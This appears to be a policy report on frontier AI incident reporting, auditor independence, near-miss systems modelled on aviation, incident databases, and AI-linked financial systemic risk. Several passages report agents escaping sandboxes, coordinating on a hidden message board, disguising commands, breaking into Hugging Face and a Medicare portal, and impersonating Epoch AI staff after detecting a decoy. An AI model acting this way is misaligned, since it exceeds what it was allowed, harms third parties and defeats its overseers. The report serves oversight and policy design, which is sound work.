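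Anthropic's publication terms look better for the public than OpenAI's, because a right to make narrow redactions is harder to interpret too broadly than a right to remove anything confidential. OpenAI's requests for delay also matter more the faster AI advances. The EU's Code normally caps such delays at 30 business days, and a company that has signed the Code would find it awkward to ask for much more. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of including four organisations that use different methods. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

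Funding can also compromise an assessor's independence. The computing credits that METR accepted from OpenAI in August are less corrupting than fees, since nobody can spend them on salaries, but an assessor that cannot work without them still depends on the company it assesses. Banks pay for their own supervision through charges that they cannot withdraw when they dislike a finding. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund that someone else distributes.

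Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. Organisations like METR know how to interpret a model's reasoning, which few security firms have had to do. But the critics have a point about the rest of the work, because METR's August agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the adequacy of its fixes, which are ordinary questions for a security firm. Because METR works with both companies, a gap in its methods could also leave the same problem undetected at each.

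### Speed and competition

The main argument for voluntary measures is that they are fast. The accord came eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and the federal guidance followed about two weeks later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and the audits that Illinois requires will not begin until 2028. METR's staff were inside Anthropic before any American law required a frontier developer to admit auditors. A treaty would need several governments to agree on a text and then ratify it. Companies can also revise a badly designed promise as soon as they discover the problem, while a legislature may take years to revisit a law.

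The usual reply is that promises fail when competition is strongest, because a company that keeps a demanding promise can lose to a rival that doesn't. If the top American companies are at most two months apart, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a leader that stopped for that long to repair its containment could lose its lead. Even a company acting in good faith could break its promise if it believed that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

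There is some evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI stopped all work on its research model after the breach, and Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Both examples are weak evidence, because OpenAI had never planned to sell the research model and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a finished product because an outside assessor objected, while a competitor was releasing its own.

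Promises can also acquire legal force. The Justice Department's guidance already cites the accord when it describes the internal controls companies should have. Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). FINRA, a similar body in finance, writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them. It works because a government agency oversees it and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. An AI version that companies could leave at will would have the same weakness as the accord.

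California law offers a quicker way to enforce parts of the accord. If the signatories included its commitments on outside audits and board committees in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, the state could fine them for breaking those commitments, which the White House cannot enforce. A company that intended to keep the commitments would lose little by including them in its framework.

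## Learning from incidents: near misses, investigations and public databases

An incident report helps prevent another failure only if someone finds out why the first one happened, warns everyone who could repeat it and checks that they have fixed the problem. The American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice deal mostly with how a developer notifies an authority. Civil aviation has spent 50 years working on investigation, warnings and follow-up checks, and many proposals for AI borrow from it.

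### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

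In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which shares such warnings between airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of hazards and of their own mistakes. As TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* explains, the reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends the pilot proof of filing.

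If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, that proof can spare the pilot a fine or suspension. This immunity applies only to inadvertent violations that are reported within 10 days by pilots with no other violation in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents to find their causes and recommend changes. It cannot fine anyone or write rules. Nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue over the underlying facts. Independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. In the TWA case, the board criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusing terms that the FAA had known about for years.

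Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a flaw in a sandbox lets agents out, and one escape in 50 causes harm. An authority that hears only about harmful escapes would learn of the flaw after 50 escapes on average. If staff reported one escape in five, the authority would learn of it after about five. Unlike a single accident, a collection of near misses also shows which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, as Hoefer notes.

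The evidence that near-miss reporting made flying safer is good but indirect. A joint body of the US government and the airlines studies accident and incident data to choose safety measures. It reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft, cockpit warnings and training also improved in those years, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from near-miss reports.

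Near-miss data can help prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. The data existed before the collision, but the FAA had not acted on it.

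### Where AI differs

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" class as aviation, civil nuclear power and sensitive research in the life sciences. The comparison seems right about how bad an accident could be, but frontier AI lacks some of the conditions that help the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) work.

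Removing names protects a pilot who reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because thousands of other pilots could have filed the same report. It would give less protection to an AI company reporting an incident with a thousand cooperating agents, since only a handful of companies could have filed that report and their rivals would probably guess which one did. ASRS reports also come from individuals, while in AI the company normally decides what to report. A confidential channel for engineers, run by a body that cannot punish them or their employers, would be closer to ASRS than California's whistleblower rules are.

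Lessons about an airliner design stay useful for decades because the design keeps flying. Developers replace AI models within months, so lessons about how one model behaves may become outdated just as quickly. Lessons about network access, stored passwords and ignored alerts should last longer, and problems of this kind explain much of what went wrong at OpenAI. Commercial secrets are a smaller obstacle to investigations than they seem, since accident investigators already examine aircraft makers' secrets under confidentiality rules.

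The hardest difference to deal with is that criminals cause some AI incidents deliberately, whereas pilots almost never want to crash. A detailed public account of how a safeguard failed could help the next criminal. The AI system may also obstruct the investigation. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. This worry is not only theoretical, since agents disguised their commands during the Hugging Face attack.

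### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The table pairs each recommendation with a gap that the 2026 incidents exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Most legal definitions require harm, so OpenAI did not have to report the message board it found in June |
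| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers models that are not on the market |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR investigated by invitation, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
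| Specify which data developers must preserve | An investigator can study only the records a developer has kept |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI finished its own inquiry before it told Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's repairs of early July failed within a day, and EU rules do not make developers routinely share lessons |

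Near misses are the most important addition, because Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. The federal guidance of October already defines near misses, but it is voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as incidents too, and lists uses for the data besides preventing a repeat, such as checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers price the risk.

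A duty to report every near miss could also overwhelm an authority if, as some researchers suspect, agents escaped from test environments thousands of times over the summer. Developers could send brief notices of every near miss and full accounts of a few. An independent investigator would then choose which cases to examine, partly at random, so that companies could not predict which accounts it would check. Doing this for a whole industry would take more people and more time than the three people who had six days at OpenAI.

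Attribution is easiest when agents behave well. A developer could send all its agents' traffic through published addresses, or attach a label with a contact to every form they submit. A label on the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have shown officers that a machine had sent it. But an agent breaking into a system has no reason to carry a label, and a list of OpenAI's own addresses would not have helped identify its agents, because they used outside services. In such cases a victim would need the developer to search its logs, so attribution depends on the rule about preserving data.

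How long developers keep logs matters as much as what the logs contain. OpenAI found the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have found the breach. The SAFE proposal, which TinyFish says has the backing of more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after an incident with an AI agent, including prompts, tool use, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish points out that such a list determines which incidents anyone can later prove happened. For example, if a developer keeps commands but not messages between agents, an investigator could see 700 separate intrusions and miss that the agents had coordinated them.

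A case from October suggests that publishing lessons does not ensure that anyone applies them. OpenAI had blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on impossible tasks and persistent models. Less than two months later, Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed.

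Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts in November, although no regulator required it. Trajectory admitted to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew that the other would publish. If so, the example is little evidence of how candid a company would be about a near miss that nobody outside it knows about.

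*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, calls for getting actionable information to the right people in time. An industry body can circulate technical details faster than a government. But evaluation firms and small developers need the same warnings, and a group of competitors cannot compel a member to admit a failure.

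### Safe harbours and lawsuits

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer observes that such a report would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. So a sensible company lawyer will advise writing less, or writing later. A safe harbour is a promise by the authorities not to use information against a company that volunteered it in good faith. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one for developers reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure.

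The objection is that a company could run a careless test, file a report and escape the consequences, leaving the victims to bear the harm. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to have the government shield AI companies from liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes him telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." By October, the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

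The administration has since moved towards safe harbours for a different group, companies that report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents. The Super Intelligence Force recommended giving them at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). A memo of 7 December then told federal agencies to spend a year encouraging such reports and to propose ways of easing the liability that comes with them. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, notes that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. Because the memo concerns the cyber threats that companies face, it would most obviously benefit a company like Hugging Face, and much less clearly OpenAI.

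Near misses are the best place to start offering developers a safe harbour for reporting. When an event has hurt someone, a safe harbour deprives the victim of evidence or a legal claim. A near miss has no victim, so the main loss is that regulators can't punish carelessness that did no damage, and they rarely learn of such carelessness anyway.

Even this protection can deprive an injured party of evidence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the message board in June under a safe harbour, carried on testing and then lost control of its agents in July. Hugging Face might want to sue and show that OpenAI had been warned. If the law barred any use of the June report, Hugging Face would lose its best proof. Aviation deals with this problem by protecting the report but not the facts in it. Under that approach, Hugging Face could still demand OpenAI's internal alerts and messages, just as if there had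 been no report. A safe harbour that covered those records as well would go too far.

Aviation's limit of one pardon every five years would not suit a developer that runs billions of tests, because the developer would soon use up its pardon. It would be better to end the protection if the developer misses an agreed date for fixing the problem. The protection should also exclude deliberate concealment, as the aviation rule excludes deliberate violations.

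IAPS also suggests an incentive that does not shield anyone. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. Good faith is hard to judge because a company that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none. Any such scheme therefore needs some estimate of how much companies leave unreported.

### What the public databases contain

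People without access to confidential reports rely mainly on two public collections. For the AI Incident Database, volunteers and editors gather news stories and other public accounts, and group those about the same event. By 13 October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and group news articles. It also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

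Incident counts depend heavily on the method. News outlets recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems between 2014 and 2024, according to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That is more than eight times as many as the AI Incident Database held a year later. The gap probably reflects what each source counts as an incident, and is weak evidence of how often AI fails.

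Both collections over-represent events that interest journalists. They will include a robotaxi crash but probably not an insurance form that a model filled in wrongly 3,000 times, and they contain few near misses because companies seldom publicise them. Reports also arrive late. In the AI Incident Database, the average delay for incidents with self-driving cars is 170 days. Neither collection shows how much people used the systems involved, so a rising count may mean more danger, more use or more press attention.

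### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for incidents. Take two invented sources, one with 40 incidents and one with 30, of which 10 appear in both. The first source contains 10 of the second source's 30 incidents, or a third. If it contains a third of all incidents too, the total is

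40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The two lists together contain 60 different incidents (40 + 30 − 10), so half of the estimated 120 are missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 70 to 160, even if chance is the only source of error.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks that assumption. If the second source's editors read the first list and add 10 incidents they would otherwise have missed, their list grows to 40 incidents, 20 of which are on both lists. The estimate falls to 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, although the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. The extra overlap makes it look as though the two sources have found most of the incidents.

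Sources can have this problem without copying each other. If both depend on newspapers, both will include famous incidents and miss obscure ones. An estimate made from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would therefore probably be too low, and it would not cover incidents that no journalist could have discovered. An estimate would instead be too high if one source covered mostly American cases and the other mostly European ones, because they would share few incidents.

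A regulator could avoid most of the problems with comparing two incident lists by compiling the second list itself. Suppose inspectors searched a random sample of a developer's logs and found 30 reportable incidents, of which the company had reported 10. The company would be reporting about a third of its incidents, and copying between the lists could not distort the result. The inspectors would still miss any incidents the logs did not record.

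### Classifying harms by phase

Abraham and colleagues propose sorting types of AI harm into phases and matching the response to the phase, which does not require data good enough to measure a rate. Public health agencies, which often have incomplete case counts, did the same with outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper uses six phases: no evidence that the harm has occurred, rare, expanding rapidly without controls, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means that the harm continues at a steady level. A rare harm might only need monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one would justify investigators or mandatory reports.

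The researchers first tested whether statistical software could identify the phase from the AI Incident Database alone. Self-driving cars made a good test because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within 10 days and state how many miles they drove. The database had 75 such incidents from 2014 to early 2025. Its monthly count was only weakly correlated with the number of mandatory reports (0.12). The software assigned both records the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

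That is a poor result for the database, though probably not quite as poor as it looks, because the database included crashes outside California and some in Teslas with a human supervising. The state's records were not meant to cover either kind. The paper also counts 85 months in a period that contains only 74 by the dates it gives.

Incident counts are more informative when compared with how much a system is used. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, but the raw count alone would not have shown this possible improvement.

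Abraham and colleagues then read the cases themselves. They set aside the Tesla incidents, concentrated on California and used the reports to work out when Waymo and Cruise had begun driving there and when Cruise had stopped. They concluded that informed people can make sound judgements from the database that software cannot. However, the same team had already analysed the state's records, so the test was not blind. A fair test would give the database to experts who had not seen those records.

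There is no official record of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to check against. The researchers had 296 incidents and estimated how widely people used deepfake tools from the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for usage and press attention, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Their six-phase rules would have classed the harm as "mitigated", but they called it endemic and unmitigated because no intervention had clearly reduced the risk. Overriding the rules may be right, but it makes the label depend on judgement as much as on data.

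The two cases also differ in who could respond. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests and regulators could investigate the company. But anonymous users had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times, and nobody could recall them.

### Beyond frontier developers

Like the deepfake tools, open-weight models spread beyond their developers' sight. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting rules aimed at frontier developers will therefore miss many future incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the escapes from OpenAI's sandbox. The demonstration is not evidence that anyone has released such a worm, but if someone did, no frontier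 developer would be in a position to report it.

Agents built on modest models pose a similar problem. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business. A threshold based on training compute does not distinguish a model that drafts letters from the same model with access to a company's bank account. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how autonomous the system is, where people use it and which tools it can operate.

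They also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain. For example, an accounting firm might use an agent from a start-up, which runs an open-weight model on a cloud company's servers. If the agent pays 200 forged invoices, the firm sees the missing money, the start-up has the agent's logs, and the cloud company knows which other customers run the same software. The model's developer may know nothing about the incident. A report from any one of them would be incomplete, and only the cloud company could warn the other customers.

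Extending the duty this far would cover many thousands of businesses with no safety staff, and many of their reports would describe ordinary software faults. Matias and Zhang would address this with shared standards and infrastructure that make reporting easier. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) review reporting systems in other sectors and favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones. Under such a system, the accounting firm might only have to file a short form naming the agent and the loss, while the start-up and the cloud company would have to keep their logs and hand them over if the same agent appeared in a second report.

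## Financial regulators and failures of shared technology

Financial regulators are familiar with problems like a cloud company running the same faulty AI agent for hundreds of customers. They have long supervised banks that are each fairly safe but depend on the same few suppliers, markets and lenders. They worry mostly that AI can turn many small risks into one large one.

### A hundred banks

Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the number of failures X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that ten or more banks fail is

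P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), summed from k = 10 to 100

If 100 banks each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that ten or more fail is about one in 13 million. If the banks' only risk is instead a shared component, such as a payments service, that has a 1% chance of failing and would bring down every bank, the chance of ten or more failures is 1%, over 100,000 times higher. Each bank's chance of failing is still 1% and the expected number of failures is still one, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

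| Source of each bank's 1% risk | Expected failures | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| All its own | 1 | 1 in 13 million |
| One-tenth from a shared component | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All from a shared component | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a little sharing matters a great deal, because almost all of the chance of a mass failure comes from the shared part of the risk.

Sharing a supplier can still be sensible for each bank. If the supplier is ten times more reliable than anything a bank could build itself, the expected number of failures among 100 banks falls from 1 to 0.1. But all 100 banks now have a one in 1,000 chance of failing together, and no single bank has a reason to consider that risk when it signs the contract.

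### How AI links firms together

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Canadian regulators use the outage, which involved no attacker and no AI, as a case study in dependence on shared suppliers. The outage caused about $5.4 billion in losses, according to Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

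The effects of an outage can spread well beyond the firms whose computers fail. As Oakes explained in a Bank of England speech, an outage can stop a firm from making payments or meeting a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral on a trade. Customers may then withdraw their money, leaving the firm less able to survive the next shock.

AI developers are becoming suppliers of this kind. According to the industry body UK Finance, the Bank of England's concerns about shared suppliers extend to frontier AI providers and cover precautionary shutdowns as well as attacks. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but that decision would be much harder if hundreds of banks ran their fraud checks on it. Banks also struggle to judge the risk themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of this industry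 group, which the Bank convenes, noting that suppliers reveal little about their models.

Trading programs can fail together without sharing a supplier. If 20 funds train models on the same price data, the models may all learn to sell after the same kind of fall, and each sale pushes the price down further for the rest. There is little direct evidence that AI has caused this. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) cites the plunge in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, but the International Monetary Fund official it relies on suggested only that AI-driven trading may have influenced the plunge. The mechanism is well established, and hedge funds with similar strategies can trigger it without AI.

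Cyberattacks are a third link. An attacker who once had to break into banks one by one could use AI agents to try the same flaw at all of them in an afternoon. The fourth link is shared financial exposure. Banks, funds and technology companies have lent to and invested in the same group of AI companies, and would all lose money if those companies did worse than expected.

### The Financial Stability Board's warning

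The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the FSB published on 31 August 2026, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system.

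The letter called cyber risk the most immediate concern. Several news reports, including *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), presented this as the most immediate threat to global finance. The FSB's press release (2026) supports a narrower reading, that cyber risk is the most immediate of the dangers from frontier AI. It also covers fragile government debt markets, private credit and high share prices, and does not rank them below AI.

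Bailey asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of models a priority, and wrote that many have no procedures for managing this (quoted in The National, 2026). He also asked financial firms to make sure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. Martin adds that firms and suppliers should prepare for disruption at several firms at once. This is harder than preparing to lose one supplier, because a bank's backup may run on the same cloud service as the system it replaces.

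The FSB cannot compel anyone to do these things. Finance ministries and central banks also have little control over when an AI company releases a model, so most of the letter's recipients lack the powers to meet its main request to governments. The board has given more guidance on how banks use AI. In October it published 12 sound practices for financial institutions, as Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. During the board's consultation in June, the law firm Linklaters described them as practices that firms "can consider adopting". In November the board made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

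### The Federal Reserve's survey and debt figures

The Federal Reserve publishes a survey twice a year of what market professionals see as the main risks to American financial stability. *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 87% named AI in the November 2026 edition, up from 50% in the spring. The figure was 30% in autumn 2025.

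These percentages come from very few people. The autumn 2025 survey had 23 respondents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025), and New York Fed staff questioned about 20 people in the spring, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026). The percentages published in November are consistent with a group of 23, of whom 20 named AI. The rise is still large, but the survey measures what these bankers, brokers and fund managers worry about, not how likely a crisis is.

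"AI" also covers several worries in these answers, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies' profits grow more slowly. In September and October, 52% of respondents feared a broad fall in risky assets and 43% named cyberattacks, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. So the 87% figure for AI doesn't measure how many people fear that an AI system will misbehave.

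The Fed's figures on borrowing are firmer evidence. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026) reports that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt to pay for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds issued by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. 信報財經新聞 reports that infrastructure debt, guarantees and leases that have not yet begun may together exceed $3 trillion.

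Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. A chipmaker buys shares in a small data-centre company, which borrows to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chips secure the loan, and the chipmaker guarantees their resale value. If demand for AI fell, the chipmaker would lose sales, its shares in the company would lose value and it would have to pay out on the guarantee, all at the same time. The Fed sees a possible benefit in large companies with plenty of cash, because they could absorb losses that would otherwise reach lenders, but those companies may be much more exposed than their balance sheets show.

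Safe AI that earned less than investors expected would be enough to cause a crash of this kind, and no frontier AI law discussed so far would prevent that.

### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, reaches similar conclusions about investment. It describes AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and more likely to spread stress between parts of the financial system. More capable agents and open-weight models have made cyberattacks and outages a more prominent threat to financial stability, and the Bank cites the year's incidents as evidence of how hard agents are to control.

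The Bank also found that the British financial system had coped well so far. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing had probably helped push up French government bond yields, but the effect on other markets, including Britain's, was limited. Swings in AI share prices, a war in the Middle East and a surge in AI-assisted hacking did not lead to a financial crisis in 2026, which tempers the more alarming statements.

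*Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (The Independent, 2025) reports that a record number of firms in the Bank's survey, published in December 2025, named cyberattacks among the biggest risks to the British financial system. The survey came before the spring and summer in which frontier models became much better at hacking. The Bank's agreement with the FSB adds less support than it seems to, because Bailey leads both.

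### The PHP flaws

The best recent example of dependence on shared technology, though from outside finance, is PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models.

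Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, so that users can install it before attackers learn what to look for. This time word of the flaw leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act faster than site administrators. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

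By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Quick patching and the restrictions on access probably helped, and real sites may have been harder to exploit than decoys. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that few sites were hit, because five days is a short time to discover a break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

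PHP differs from the component in the 100-bank example because its users can act separately. Each site runs its own copy of PHP, which the site's administrators can patch, restrict or take offline. A bank that rents a model from an AI company has no copy of its own to repair. The company can fix the model for all its customers in minutes, but until it does, they can only stop using it.

Faster patching also creates risks. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that organisations face more operational risk if they cannot keep up with the new pace of fixes. Installing fixes with less testing is also risky, since the July 2024 outage began with a security update.

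### How financial authorities work together

Financial authorities have spent decades learning to spot risks that no single firm can see. They begin with common indicators such as the credit gap, which compares a country's total private debt, as a share of its economy, with the long-term trend. In October 2025, the FSB examined how authorities could track AI adoption and firms' reliance on a few suppliers, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

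In a stress test, a supervisor gives every large bank the same hypothetical recession and checks which would run short of capital. Using the same scenario can reveal, for example, that ten banks plan to sell the same bonds to the same buyers. Britain also has cyber tests, in which hired specialists attack a firm's live systems, and UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering adding AI scenarios.

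The FSB published a standard format for incident reports in 2025 so that a bank hit by an outage in several countries can describe it the same way in each. The supervisors of a cross-border bank also meet in a college, led by the supervisor from the bank's home country. The platform that Narayan wants American states to use for frontier AI reports comes from the same tradition of cooperation among financial regulators. Nothing similar to a college exists for frontier AI developers. A college for OpenAI could have brought together the AI Office, California and Australia while the company was still investigating the Medicare breach, but only if someone had told the college about the breach.

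### A global database of AI incidents in finance

Gupta and colleagues propose a shared database that only financial regulators could add cases to. When they searched public AI incident databases in December 2024, they found that several trading incidents known from the news or regulators' websites were missing. Firms report such events to regulators confidentially, and the reports seldom become public.

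Each entry would have 15 fields covering the market, trading volume, the effect on prices and the type of AI system. To protect trade secrets, regulators would give percentages instead of amounts and leave out all dates and times. They would report an incident only if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or volume by more than 20% from its 30-day average.

The volume threshold looks too low. A stock that normally trades a million shares a day would pass it at 1.2 million, which can happen whenever the company announces its results. The price threshold looks too high for large markets. A 4% fall in every major stock index on one day would be serious but would not meet it. Both thresholds also require someone to establish that AI drove the trades, which regulators have not managed to do for August 2024.

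Leaving out dates is a bigger flaw. Ten similar failures in one morning may be the start of a crisis, but users of the database could not distinguish them from ten spread over five years, which would be a nuisance. Giving related incidents a common code would solve this without revealing when they happened.

Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published cases. In this data, the type of AI system affected trading behaviour more than location did. The test shows that the database could be analysed for such patterns, but the patterns come from the assumptions used to create the data.

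### An early warning system modelled on bank rules

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes applying the rules for banks to frontier developers themselves. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, whereas microprudential rules protect individual firms. Mehta argues that AI policy has plenty of microprudential measures, such as tests of individual models, but very few macroprudential ones. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

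One layer deals with warnings. Company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists with a plan already prepared, such as cutting a system off from the network. OpenAI's message board would have qualified as a warning in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, and staff who thought the test could safely continue might not have reported the message board.

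The other layer sets safety requirements using three indicators. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

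Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with each tester's hours multiplied by a weight for independence and a weight for access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. For example, employees with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 who test a model for 1,000 hours add 500 to the total. Fully independent outsiders who test it for 1,000 hours through the public interface add 200.

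The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also scored from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and in long tasks. A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS would lead to tighter controls, such as more audits, fewer tools or a slower rollout. Requirements would also tighten for everyone if the industry's combined ECAR rose quickly.

### Problems with the indicators

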